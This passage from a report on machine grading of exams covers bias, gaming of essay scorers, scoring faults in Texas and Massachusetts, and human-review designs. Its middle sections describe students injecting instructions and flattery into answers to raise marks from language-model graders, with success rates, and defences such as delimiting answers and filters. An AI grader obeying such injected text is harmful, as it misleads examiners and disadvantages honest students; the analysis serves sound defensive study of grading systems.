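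Dialect is the clearest case of this, but there is little evidence from exams. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score text during the training of other models. On average, they matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream white American English, and they often gave the mainstream version of a text a higher score. This is a reason to test AI graders for the same bias, but it doesn't show how many marks students would lose. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of research on second-language tests, found nine studies that compared groups of students, none of which compared dialects.

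Those nine studies were also small, with a median of 34 people per group. With marking errors as large as those in the earlier ten-answer example, a group of 34 gives a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the 0.10 limit in the 2012 thresholds. A finding of "no significant bias" from such a sample is therefore very weak evidence that bias is absent. Samples are smaller still for combinations of groups, such as girls who speak Spanish at home. Even Gayed's 12,100 essays included only 15 by German speakers in the low band.

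The evidence is weaker for disability than for first language. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) compared nine scoring methods by disability and by English-learner status, but the methods are old. The feedback experiment only attached a label to essays, so it can't show how a model marks the work of a student with dyslexia. Researchers could test that in a science exam by taking dyslexic students' answers, correcting only the spelling and having the model mark both versions. The marks should be the same unless the rubric gives credit for spelling.

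### When the human marks are biased too

Comparing the machine's marks for students from different groups who received the same human marks is a reliable test for bias only if the human marks are fair. If human markers give students in one group 2 marks too few and the machine does the same, the comparison shows no bias. A machine that marked those students fairly would appear to favour them by 2 marks.

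In the Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, the human markers had received anti-bias training but still gave slightly higher marks to Asian and Pacific Islander students than to Black students. The Learning Agency points out that this could reflect unequal schooling as well as any bias among the markers. It therefore looked at whether ChatGPT scored the groups differently from the human markers. This comparison helps to decide whether a machine would make things worse, but it doesn't establish that either set of marks is fair.

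The objection is weaker against tests that don't rely on a human mark. If changing a label or correcting spelling that isn't being assessed changes the grade, the machine is responding to something it should ignore. Exam bodies can run the same test on human markers, as Baird did with names and handwriting on A-level scripts, and compare the size of the effects.

These tests cover only the features that researchers think to change. Results from another part of the exam can help find others. If two groups do equally well on multiple-choice science questions but one gets lower marks for its written answers, examiners should read a sample of those answers to find out why. That group may be worse at explaining science, or the markers may dislike the way it writes. In the second case, the exam body should correct the human marks before using them to fine-tune or test a model.

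## Tests with answers written to fool the grader

Agreement figures come mostly from students' sincere attempts at the question, so they are very weak evidence of how an AI grader handles answers written to exploit it. If one answer in 500 contained a trick, a validation sample of 500 would include about one, and QWK would hardly change even if the grader gave that answer undeserved full marks.

An AI grader relies on correlations between essay quality and features such as length and rare words. Students who know that it rewards these features can also break the correlations by adding them without writing a better essay.

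### The challenges to e-rater

ETS tested whether people could fool its own feature-based essay-marking software, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human markers then read the same essays. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, report that the experts succeeded with 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high, but only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked especially well. Because specialists wrote the essays, the success rate of 26 out of 30 doesn't predict how often students would succeed.

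Later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human markers. The GRE also uses e-rater only to check a human mark, and if the two differ, a second person reads the essay. The final mark always comes from people, so a student who fools e-rater gains little more than another human reading. ETS researchers recommended this arrangement for a different reason: e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher marks than people did.

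Les Perelman of MIT built a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. In *BABEL Generator*, he lists e-rater's marks for 38 of these essays. The marks ranged from 4 to 6 on a six-point scale.

ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 nonsense essays on 100 exam topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which also measured coherence, gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still far too high.

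The researchers then trained a detector on e-rater's own measurements. In a test on 41,260 essays, it separated nonsense from real essays without error. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Human markers had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or no mark. The paper's summary gives the number flagged as 76, which is the count for only one of the five writing tasks.

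Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could use the generator during an exam. He had built it to show that students could put the features e-rater rewards into any essay, however incoherent. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce text like the generator's, and concede that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable writing may be harder to detect. The generated essays were easy to detect because their vocabulary scores didn't overlap with those of the real essays.

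Researchers still disagree about how much a student could gain from a milder version. In 2014, Bejar and colleagues tested one by replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater mark. This suggests that memorising a list of impressive words would rarely change a student's mark, but the test did not cover larger changes, such as adding whole paragraphs.

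### Padding and keywords

Language models can respond quite differently to padding. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system in which GPT-5 models look for specified features in an answer and a regression turns these into a mark from 1 to 5. The answers came from a test of personal and professional skills, where students describe how they would handle a difficult situation. Walsh and Ivan added text to 545 answers and had the system mark them again.

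| Text added | Average length in words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| The whole answer a second time | 107 | 2.82 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A retelling of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising respectful behaviour | 66 | 3.28 |

In Walsh and Ivan's study, repeating the answer lowered marks, whereas an earlier study of a fine-tuned model found that it raised them by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Adding the stock sentence raised marks a little on average. It probably helped weak answers more, because the spread of marks narrowed from 1.17 to 1.02. Part of that gain may be legitimate, since the sentence describes behaviour that the test looks for. But the sentence is also easy to memorise, and Walsh and Ivan note that such phrases are already common in this type of test. Both work for the company behind the scoring system,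 and the test is mainly for practice, so the result needs repeating on a high-stakes exam.

Test results for one grading program don't reliably predict results for another. In 2014, Higgins and Heilman found that three programs for marking short answers differed greatly in how easily they were fooled by extra length, words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary. A program's design wasn't enough to predict its weaknesses.

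The gap between grading accuracy on ordinary answers and on exploitative ones is especially clear in a medical exam. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines software from the US National Board of Medical Examiners that gives each answer the same verdict as the most similar answer a person has marked. On real answers to 71 questions, the software scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. The researchers then simulated students who didn't know the answer.

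| Simulated answer | Wrongly accepted at first | After training on all three kinds | After training on the other two kinds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| A list of right and wrong diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

The exam's rules count a list containing a wrong diagnosis as incorrect, but the software often matched such a list to a correct answer. Training on simulated answers helped a lot, and performance on real answers stayed high. The last column, which shows the results of training on other kinds of trick, matters most for an exam body because it can't foresee every trick. That training protected well against summaries and lists but not at all against copied words.

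GPT-4, given only the question and the answer, wrongly accepted 1% of the lists, 3% of the summaries and 11% of the copied words. Each figure comes from about 100 answers, so GPT-4's worse result than the older software on copied words may be due to chance. Its advantage on lists is too large to be chance.

### Confident but wrong

A student can also try to persuade the grader. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to up to 540 mathematics problems, then added sentences that didn't change the mathematics, such as flattery or claims of expert approval. All 14 models they tested were susceptible to this. The largest average increase was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, when GPT-3.5 Turbo marked one set of problems. Larger models weren't much more resistant, and warning the models about persuasion only partly helped.

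These gains are small, at most about 0.3 marks out of 5, and some attempts backfired. On all six sets of problems, one of the larger models gave lower marks to answers that appealed to sympathy. All the models tested are now old. Still, one exam mark can decide a grade, and some students naturally write more confidently than others, often with no intention of cheating.

### Answers that give the model orders

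In a prompt injection, a student's answer includes text that the grading model may treat as an instruction. A prompted language model receives the rubric and the answer in the same stream of text, with no guarantee that it will follow only the examiner's instructions. Feature engines and answer-matching software don't follow written instructions, so this attack doesn't work on them.

Karjus and colleagues tested injected text on the Estonian essays, using a simple prompt with no protection against it. The injected text raised the total by an average of 6.43 marks out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 marks, and one gained 16.

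Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on ordinary exam material, in *Important You should give me full credits!*. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, and had five models mark the answers with and without injected text. The attacker knew neither the question nor the rubric and used the same text for every question, as a student preparing the text before an exam would have to. Some texts were short and written by hand, some were written by a second model that revised them based on the marks they received, and some were much longer.

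On average, 56.9% of the attempts raised the mark, counting any increase, however small. Some marks would have risen on a second run even without the injected text, but chance can't explain the worst results. The short handwritten texts raised every mark that Llama-3.1-8B gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Its marks rose in fewer than 10% of cases with either the short texts or the machine-revised ones, but the long texts raised its marks on 20% to 72% of answers.

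Programming assignments have the same problem. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) altered about 25,000 submissions and found that all six models they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. They measured success by comparing each model's mark with the correct mark rather than with the mark the same model gave the unaltered work, so ordinary leniency may have inflated their figures.

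### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to mark where the student's text begins and ends, and to tell the model that everything inside is material to grade, not instructions. Li and colleagues found that such warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but most models remained vulnerable. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the short texts fell from 84–91% to 56%. Llama-3.1-8B still gave higher marks in 95% of cases.

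The placement of a warning may matter. In one small model, a warning before the student's answer reduced attention to the injected text by about 55%, compared with roughly 30% for a warning after the answer. Attention is only an indirect sign of what affects a mark, so an exam body should test placement on its own system.

A separate filter can screen answers before they reach the grader. The best one in the study, PIGuard, caught 94% of the short injected texts, 88% of the machine-revised ones and 78% of the long ones. Another filter caught 96% of the short texts but only 3% of the long ones, so doing well against familiar attacks doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch new ones. With PIGuard in place, between 15% and 23% of the long texts still raised the mark, depending on the grading model. Those figures assume that every answer the filter catches gets the mark it would have had without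 the injected text. In practice, someone has to remove the text and mark the answer again.

The published figures imply that the PIGuard filter wrongly flags about 0.4% of honest answers, or about 12,000 answers in an exam with 100,000 candidates and 30 answers each. If one answer in a thousand contained injected text and the filter caught 94% of them, it would flag about 2,800 more. Roughly four out of five flagged answers would therefore be honest. The flagged answers would make up only 0.5% of the 3 million, so people could reread them all, but automatically giving them zero would punish mostly innocent students. For example, a computing student might quote an injected instruction because the question asked about one.

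Li and colleagues also screened the grader's written reasons, because these sometimes showed that the model had followed instructions in the student's answer. This extra check is useful, but it misses undeserved marks when the written reasons sound ordinary.

Screening for unusual answers can catch more than one kind of trick. Cahill and colleagues measured how closely the words in an essay were related in meaning, which doesn't depend on recognising a particular nonsense generator. On four writing tasks, the most coherent nonsense essays scored only as high as the least coherent real ones. On the fifth, where students summarised and compared two sources, the two groups' scores overlapped considerably, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of the nonsense would also flag many honest students.

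### Writing for the machine

Many students will learn what a grader rewards, though most will never try to hijack it. The post *a few more e rater notes*, on the English-test blog TOEFL Resources, argues that this favours wealthier students, because those who can afford preparation classes learn to include the features that raise e-rater's marks, while poorer students believe the official advice and concentrate on critical thinking.

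Some of the GRE evidence fits this account. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater marked essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human markers did, but that researchers saw no such gap for Taiwan, which shares the language. This suggests that how students prepare contributes to the gap. According to *toefl gangnam style part four*, on the same blog, a study of GRE essays suggested that e-rater may give too much credit for memorised template text, which human markers treat neutrally. ETS researchers also found that e-rater overvalued length and was too lenient on grammar, so templates may explain only part of the gap.

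None of these sources measures whether machine marking has changed what teachers teach. Students memorised phrases for human examiners too, so templates in essays aren't enough to show that the software caused the problem. A test could introduce machine marking in some schools a year or two before others and compare essays from both groups over time. Examiners who didn't know which group an essay came from would also mark them all. If the machine's marks rose faster than the examiners' in the schools that started early, students there would be learning to raise their machine marks without writing better.

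## Records from exams already graded by machine

In the trials and experiments so far, no student's result depended on the machine's marks. Several American states already use machine marking in exams that count. Their records, the fullest of which is from Texas, show some faults that trials would miss. Most of these records come from complaints, though, so they are harder to interpret than they look.

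### How Texas marks written answers

Texas children take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from third grade through high school. Many students meet one of the state's graduation requirements by earning a minimum score. The results also determine much of each school's and district's A–F rating, and after five failing years in a row, the state can close a school or replace the district's elected board.

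A 2023 redesign of Texas's state tests increased the number of written answers six- or sevenfold. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 once software did most of the marking, which began in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency estimates that this saves $15 million to $20 million a year. The 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), and software alone marked about three-quarters of them. The saving works out to roughly $1.30 to $1.70 per machine-marked answer.

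The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how an automated engine scored 9.7 million answers in reading and writing. The engine was trained on 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring, and is not a prompted language model. It scored every exam answer, and about 28% then went to people, who didn't see the engine's score and whose own score became final. About a third of these were a random sample for checking the engine. The engine flagged the rest because it had low confidence in its score or the answer was unusual, for example in its vocabulary. During the exam period, the contractor retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample and rescored everything.

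Some answers got an automatic zero without reaching a person, including essays of eight words or fewer, answers mostly in Spanish, and essays with at least 80% of the text copied from the passage or the instructions. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays, or about 56,000, got a zero this way, and many of them probably deserved it. But in a letter about the previous exam, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the Texas Education Agency had told districts that very short, copied and foreign-language answers went to trained human scorers. Either the practice changed within a few months or the letter was wrong.

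### The early zeros

The number of zeros on written answers rose across the state in December 2023, when the grading engine was first used. The agency gave two explanations other than the engine. Most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score, and the scoring rules had changed. In December 2022, only students who wrote nothing got a zero, but the new rubric also allows a zero for an answer that lacks any coherent structure or evidence.

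The first explanation doesn't fit the Lewisville district, where some high school students take the test for the first time in December and the superintendent still saw a "drastic increase" in zeros. The new rubric could explain that increase, because it came into use between the two Decembers. The zeros continued in the spring, when many more students took the test for the first time. Voice Media Group quotes the Dallas superintendent as saying 45% to 50% of the district's students got a zero on their essays.

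Comparing exams from before STAAR had the new rubric and machine scoring with exams from after it had both can't show which change was responsible. The Texas test of English proficiency has the same problem, as the Texas Tribune reports that scores have been low since a redesign that also introduced computer scoring. For STAAR, a better comparison would be with spring 2023, when the test already had the new rubric but people still did the marking. It would be better still to count how many zeros people and the engine gave to the same answers.

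The agency's report on spring 2024 provides some of this evidence. On every question, the engine's average score was within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, the limit from the 2012 framework. This makes false zeros on a huge scale unlikely, but there could still be many. For example, if essays were scored out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.7, the engine could have given zeros to a tenth of all essays when each deserved a 4, and its average would have fallen by only 0.4, just inside the limit. The comparison also left out the automatic zeros.

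### What the rescoring figures can show

A district or family that disputes a score can ask for a person to regrade the answers. This costs $50 per test, but the state waives the fee if the score goes up. The table combines figures from *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026) with 2025 figures from *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025).

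| Spring reading tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200, with some reviews unfinished | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the others. The Dallas district says its review requests alone covered more than 4,600 answers that year, so the state and the district must have counted different things.

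About one request in five led to a higher score in 2026. This rate can't be applied to all scores, because districts chose which tests to send and the fee gave them a reason to choose those most likely to go up. There were about 42,900 more requests in 2026 than in 2025 but only about 7,100 more raised scores, or 17% of the additional requests. This is consistent with districts having sent their strongest cases first, but it is only suggestive because other things also changed between the two years.

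Ordinary disagreement between markers could produce a similar figure. Suppose two competent markers give different totals to 40% of essays, and neither is harsher overall. A second reading of a random batch would then raise 20% of the scores and lower another 20%. Texas doesn't lower scores on review, so its records would show only the increases.

The 13,300 raised scores are about 0.4% of the 3.2 million reading tests that students took in spring 2026. This isn't an error rate, because nobody asked for a review of about 98% of the tests, though Texas officials have used similarly small percentages to defend the system. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the more than 250 districts and charter networks that asked for reviews had at least one score go up. That figure shows very little, because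 if each test had a 21% chance of being raised, a district that sent only ten would have a 90% chance of at least one increase.

Of the answers whose scores were raised, computers had first scored 58% and people 42%. People gave the final score on only about 28% of answers in 2024, so if that share was similar in 2026, human scores were raised disproportionately often. This doesn't show that people marked worse, since about two-thirds of the answers they received were ones the engine had flagged as difficult or unusual.

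To compare the engine with human scorers fairly, the state would have to publish whether the engine or a person first scored each contested test, including tests whose scores stayed the same. If the engine first scored 72% of all contested tests, 17% of its scores went up, compared with 31% of the human scores. If it first scored only half, the result is reversed, with 24% of the engine's scores going up and 17% of the human scores.

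When the Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed a suit by school districts in July 2025, it noted that a rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was" right. The ruling didn't establish that the engine was accurate, because the court was deciding whether the education commissioner had exceeded his authority, and the districts had offered no testing experts to answer the state's.

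In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. The scoring rules may explain why the increases were so large. Two readers each give an essay up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions such as spelling, and their scores are added together. A reader who gives zero for ideas must also give zero for conventions. If both readers gave 1 point for ideas instead of 0, the total would rise by 4 points with 1 point each for conventions, or by 6 with 2 points each.

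So even a very large increase can come from one borderline judgement, but that doesn't explain why people disagreed with the original score so often. Districts may have sent in mainly zeros, which can only go up, or the engine may have scored young children's writing too harshly. The automatic zeros may also be a cause. In 2024 they made up a larger share of essay scores in third grade than in any other grade, but no published figures connect them with the increases.

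Whatever caused the low scores, raising them changed results for students and schools. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 contested tests received higher scores, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. The school's principal doubted that parents would risk $50 on a rescore. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six schools in the Arlington district moved up a letter grade. The district had submitted more than 4,000 tests at a cost of over $200,000, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. A student whose test was just as badly underscored keeps the low score if the district doesn't pay for reviews.

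### An audit that would give an error rate

To find out how often the engine is wrong, the state would need a random sample of all the tests the engine marked, including the automatic zeros and the tests that nobody contested. Two people would mark each test blind, as in the validation protocol, and scores could go down as well as up. The audit would report how many students had ended up at the wrong performance level, by grade and by student group. With 5,000 tests and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points.

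A similar sample of tests marked by people would show how often ordinary human scoring puts a student at the wrong level. If the engine misplaced 5% of students and people misplaced 4%, replacing the engine with human markers would lower the error rate by only one percentage point.

Texas already checks its automated scoring engine against human scorers. In spring 2024, people scored about 927,000 randomly chosen answers without seeing the engine's scores, and the Texas Education Agency reports that the engine met the criteria on every question. Those criteria covered average scores and agreement with people, but not how many students would have passed or failed. The contractor had also retrained the engine on some of the same answers, which makes the agreement look better than it would on new ones. However, the sample includes answers that the engine would have sent to a person anyway, so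 the scores it gave alone may have been more accurate than its scores across the whole sample.

The state could come much closer to measuring an error rate without collecting many new scores. It would have to use only answers the engine hadn't trained on, add a sample of the automatic zeros, and work out each student's performance level under both sets of scores.

### The 27,200 students with extra credit

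In September 2026, a month before the rescoring figures came out, Texas announced that about 27,200 students would receive extra credit on their reading tests. This credit came from a different process than the 13,300 raised scores and involved a different type of question. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), which reprints a Texas Tribune story, reports that the extra credit was for "text entry" questions, where students type a number, a word or a short phrase. An agency spokesman said that the automated scoring engine had graded none of these answers.

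The agency's content experts found them in an annual review of answers that don't fit the original scoring rules. The spokesman gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". The figure of 27,200 students therefore doesn't measure how well the engine marks essays, and adding it to the 13,300 would be a mistake.

The review is still a useful comparison, because it raised twice as many scores as the appeals did without requiring anyone to complain or pay. It covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on 1.7% of them. Five districts and nine schools got a better rating as a result. But a misspelled word is much easier to check than an essay, since one decision to accept "ferst" can apply to every student who typed it.

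### The Massachusetts essays

In a clearer case of machine-marked essays receiving wrong scores, Massachusetts found in 2025 that about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays had been scored incorrectly (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue but didn't say what had gone wrong. It also said that the fault had affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, which doesn't match the total of nearly ten essays per district.

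The state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report errors. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, regraded three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state said it had resolved the issue by early August.

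People also score 10% of MCAS essays as a check on the machine. If the faulty essays were spread evenly, about 140 of them would have been among the 75,000 that people read. Comparing average scores wouldn't have revealed them, because even if each faulty score was 3 points too low, the overall average would have dropped by less than 0.006 points. A list of the largest gaps between human and machine scores might have revealed the fault immediately, because a 0 next to a 6 would stand out. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results, but how the state uses the human scores may matter as much as how many it collects.

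The technical issue also may not have been the only problem. ClassCloud, a company newsletter, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the machine had taken off points without good reason, for example when students quoted the passage without quotation marks. That would be a fault in how the machine scored essays, and correcting a temporary failure might not fix it. The newsletter also quotes a spokesman for New Jersey's education department as saying that machines alone scored about 90% of the essays in the state's tests the year before. If a fault like the one in Massachusetts occurred there, it could be discovered only through the remaining 10% or by someone outside the scoring process.

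### How faults come to light

Machine-scored tests had serious errors long before computers marked essays. Education Week reported that a programming error in 1999 gave about 250,000 students in six states wrong scores on the TerraNova test. The error made percentile rankings too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. A statistician at Tennessee's education department found it after noticing that two-thirds of the state's scores had fallen.

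The following year, more than 47,000 students in Minnesota received wrong scores on a mathematics test. *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000) reports that 7,930 of them had passed but were told they had failed, and that 54 seniors were wrongly denied diplomas. About one in six of the wrong scores therefore changed a pass into a fail.

After the October 2005 SAT, a US college admission test, the College Board admitted to giving about 4,000 students wrong scores. Honawar reports in *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes* (2006) that the scoring company then discovered it had never rechecked 27,000 of the 495,000 tests. When it rechecked them, it found another 375 students whose scores were too low.

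A human also scores every GRE essay that the e-rater software scores. Comparing the two sets of scores showed that e-rater tended to score essays from mainland China higher than human raters did.

| Fault | Who found it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| TerraNova, 1999 | A state statistician | Two-thirds of Tennessee's scores had fallen |
| SAT, the last 375 scores | The scoring company | Rechecking tests it had missed |
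| GRE, leniency toward one group | The test maker's researchers | Comparing human and machine marks by country |
| MCAS, 2025 | A teacher | Reading students' essays next to their scores |
| Texas text entry, 2026 | The state's content experts | A yearly review of answers that didn't fit the rules |

The TerraNova error changed so many scores that it showed in the averages. The MCAS fault affected only one essay in 540, too few to noticeably change the averages, but some of the scores were obviously wrong to anyone who read the essays. A bias like e-rater's is harder to spot by either method, because each mark may look defensible and finding the pattern requires human marks for many students in each group.

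An exam body needs all of these checks, and the one that worked in Massachusetts requires teachers to see both the essays and the scores. After the first machine-marked STAAR exam, Texas didn't release students' answers because it might reuse the questions. District officials could make an appointment to view essays that scored zero, but the Texas Education Agency wouldn't discuss the scoring or take rescore requests at these appointments. Officials couldn't view essays with higher scores, such as one that deserved a 9 but got a 4.

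## Studies of human checking and of public acceptance

Massachusetts had people score 10% of its essays as a check on the machine, but it was a teacher outside that process who found the faulty scores. A human check corrects a wrong mark only if someone sees the script and notices the mistake. Exam bodies can decide how many scripts people see, but they have less control over how often reviewers notice mistakes, and few researchers have measured this.

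### Five ways to divide the work

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Human marking saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person marks, the machine checks | Human slips that leave a large gap between the two marks | Mistakes that the person and the machine share | None, unless the machine replaces a second human marker |
| The machine marks, a person approves every mark | Any error, if the person reads the answer | Whatever the person doesn't question | Little, if the person reads everything |
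| People re-mark a random sample | Errors in the sample, and faults common enough to show up there | One-off errors outside the sample | Everything outside the sample |
| People re-mark flagged scripts | Errors that come with a sign of doubt | Errors the machine makes confidently | Everything unflagged |
| People monitor statistics | Sudden or widespread shifts | Individual errors, and errors that cancel out | Nearly all |

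AI can be used to check a human examiner's marking. The examiner works as usual, the AI marks the same script separately, and software compares the two marks. If they differ widely, the script goes to a senior examiner. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the Cambridge-led project behind Corsi and colleagues' study, lists this as one of three ways a university might use AI. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) explored it on 70 handwritten exams, with GPT as the second marker. According to idw, a German science news service, researchers in Passau asked trained markers and GPT to grade the same 300 macroeconomics answers, and concluded that AI would make a suitable second examiner.

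It is hard to decide how large a gap between the human and machine marks should trigger a review. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the averaged machine mark came within three marks of the human mark on only 33% of assignments, so a limit of three marks would have required a second reading of two-thirds of the work. A wider limit would mainly flag the best and worst work, because the models use a narrower range of marks than humans do, and most of the human marks flagged may be sound. A fairer rule would compare each gap with the usual gap for work at the same level.

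*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a system for marking school essays in which two people each give 1 to 6 points. Their scores are added if they differ by no more than one. Otherwise an expert decides. The researchers replaced one of the two people with GPT-4. This saves labour only where two people used to mark every script. If a machine gave 5 to every essay worth 6, the strongest students would each lose a point, and the expert would never see those essays.

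When a human must approve every mark, the reviewer opens the answer, sees the machine's mark and its reasons, and accepts or changes the mark. The approval records don't show whether the reviewer read each answer, although this looks like the safest design and appeals to institutions with legal duties of human oversight.

Checking a random sample of marks corrects few errors, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how many marks are wrong, including errors of a kind nobody expected. If the sample shows that the machine mishandles one question, people can re-mark that question for every student.

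Statistical monitoring usually checks the machine's average marks for sudden changes, but Corsi and colleagues suggest that a frozen model could also be used to detect changes in human marking standards between years. Their models gave almost the same mark every time they re-marked an assignment. However, the models also give higher marks for length and rich vocabulary. If students started to write longer essays, the machine's average might rise, and human markers whose standards hadn't changed would appear to have become harsher.

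### How many errors survive

The share of marks still wrong after review is

$$r = e\,(1 - c\,d)$$

where $e$ is the share wrong beforehand, $c$ is the share of those wrong marks that reach a reviewer, and $d$ is the share of those that the reviewer puts right. Suppose a machine marks 10,000 scripts and gets 4% of them, or 400, seriously wrong.

| Design | Scripts people read | Wrong marks that reach a person | Still wrong after perfect review | Still wrong if reviewers miss half |
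|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random quarter | 2,500 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Flagged quarter, capturing 60% of errors | 2,500 | 240 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Every script | 10,000 | 400 | 0% | 2.0% |

Careful review of the flagged quarter of scripts leaves fewer errors than half-attentive review of every script, and requires only a quarter of the reading. Reviewers who see every script would have to catch 60% of the errors to match that result. An exam body that can't pay for careful reading of 10,000 scripts may therefore do better to have a well-chosen 2,500 read carefully.

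Reviewers can also change correct marks to incorrect ones. If they did this to 1% of the correct marks they saw, reviewing everything would create 96 new errors, and reviewing only the flagged quarter would create about 23.

In the flagged design, 160 wrong marks remain among the 7,500 scripts that nobody checks. If the exam body also checked a random 5% of those scripts, it would have 375 more to read and would find only about eight of the errors. But it could then estimate that roughly 2% of the unflagged marks were wrong, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Without that sample, it could not tell how well its flags worked. Texas uses both flags and a random sample.

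### A trustworthy sign of doubt

Flagging marks for human checking works better than random selection only if the machine's wrong marks can be distinguished from its right ones before anyone checks them. The simplest approach is to have the model output a confidence level with each mark. Corsi and colleagues did this in 4,123 to 4,131 calls per model, covering every prompt they tried, but the confidence levels were useless for identifying wrong marks.

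| Model | Average stated confidence, out of 100 | Most common value | Correlation between confidence and size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62, in 56% of replies | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85, in 47% of replies | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78, in 39% of replies | 0.113 |

A useful confidence score would have a clearly negative correlation with error, but for Gemini and GPT, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Confidence also depended far more on which model graded the essay than on the essay itself. A rule that sent every mark with a confidence below 70 to a person would have flagged nearly all of Claude's marks and none of Gemini's.

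*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reached a more favourable result on chemistry and school science answers, where stated confidence was the best calibrated of the signals it compared. Calibration means that marks with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Good calibration isn't enough for deciding which marks to flag, because a model that marks 80% of answers correctly and reports 80% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate the good marks from the bad. The study also found that confidence bunched near the top of the scale, so a threshold has to be set for the particular model. The type of work may matter too, since a model probably has clearer grounds for doubting a chemistry answer than an essay's argument.

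Researchers can also derive confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible mark. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) adjusted those probabilities with a single constant, so that they matched how often the model was right, and sent uncertain answers to people. On three sets of short answers, the model marked 35% to 65% of the answers itself, with a QWK of at least 0.80, and people had to mark the rest. The model's QWK on the answers sent to people was 0.347 lower. Its confidence was clearly informative, though some of the gap may arise because the easy answers include more obvious zeros and full marks, which raise QWK.

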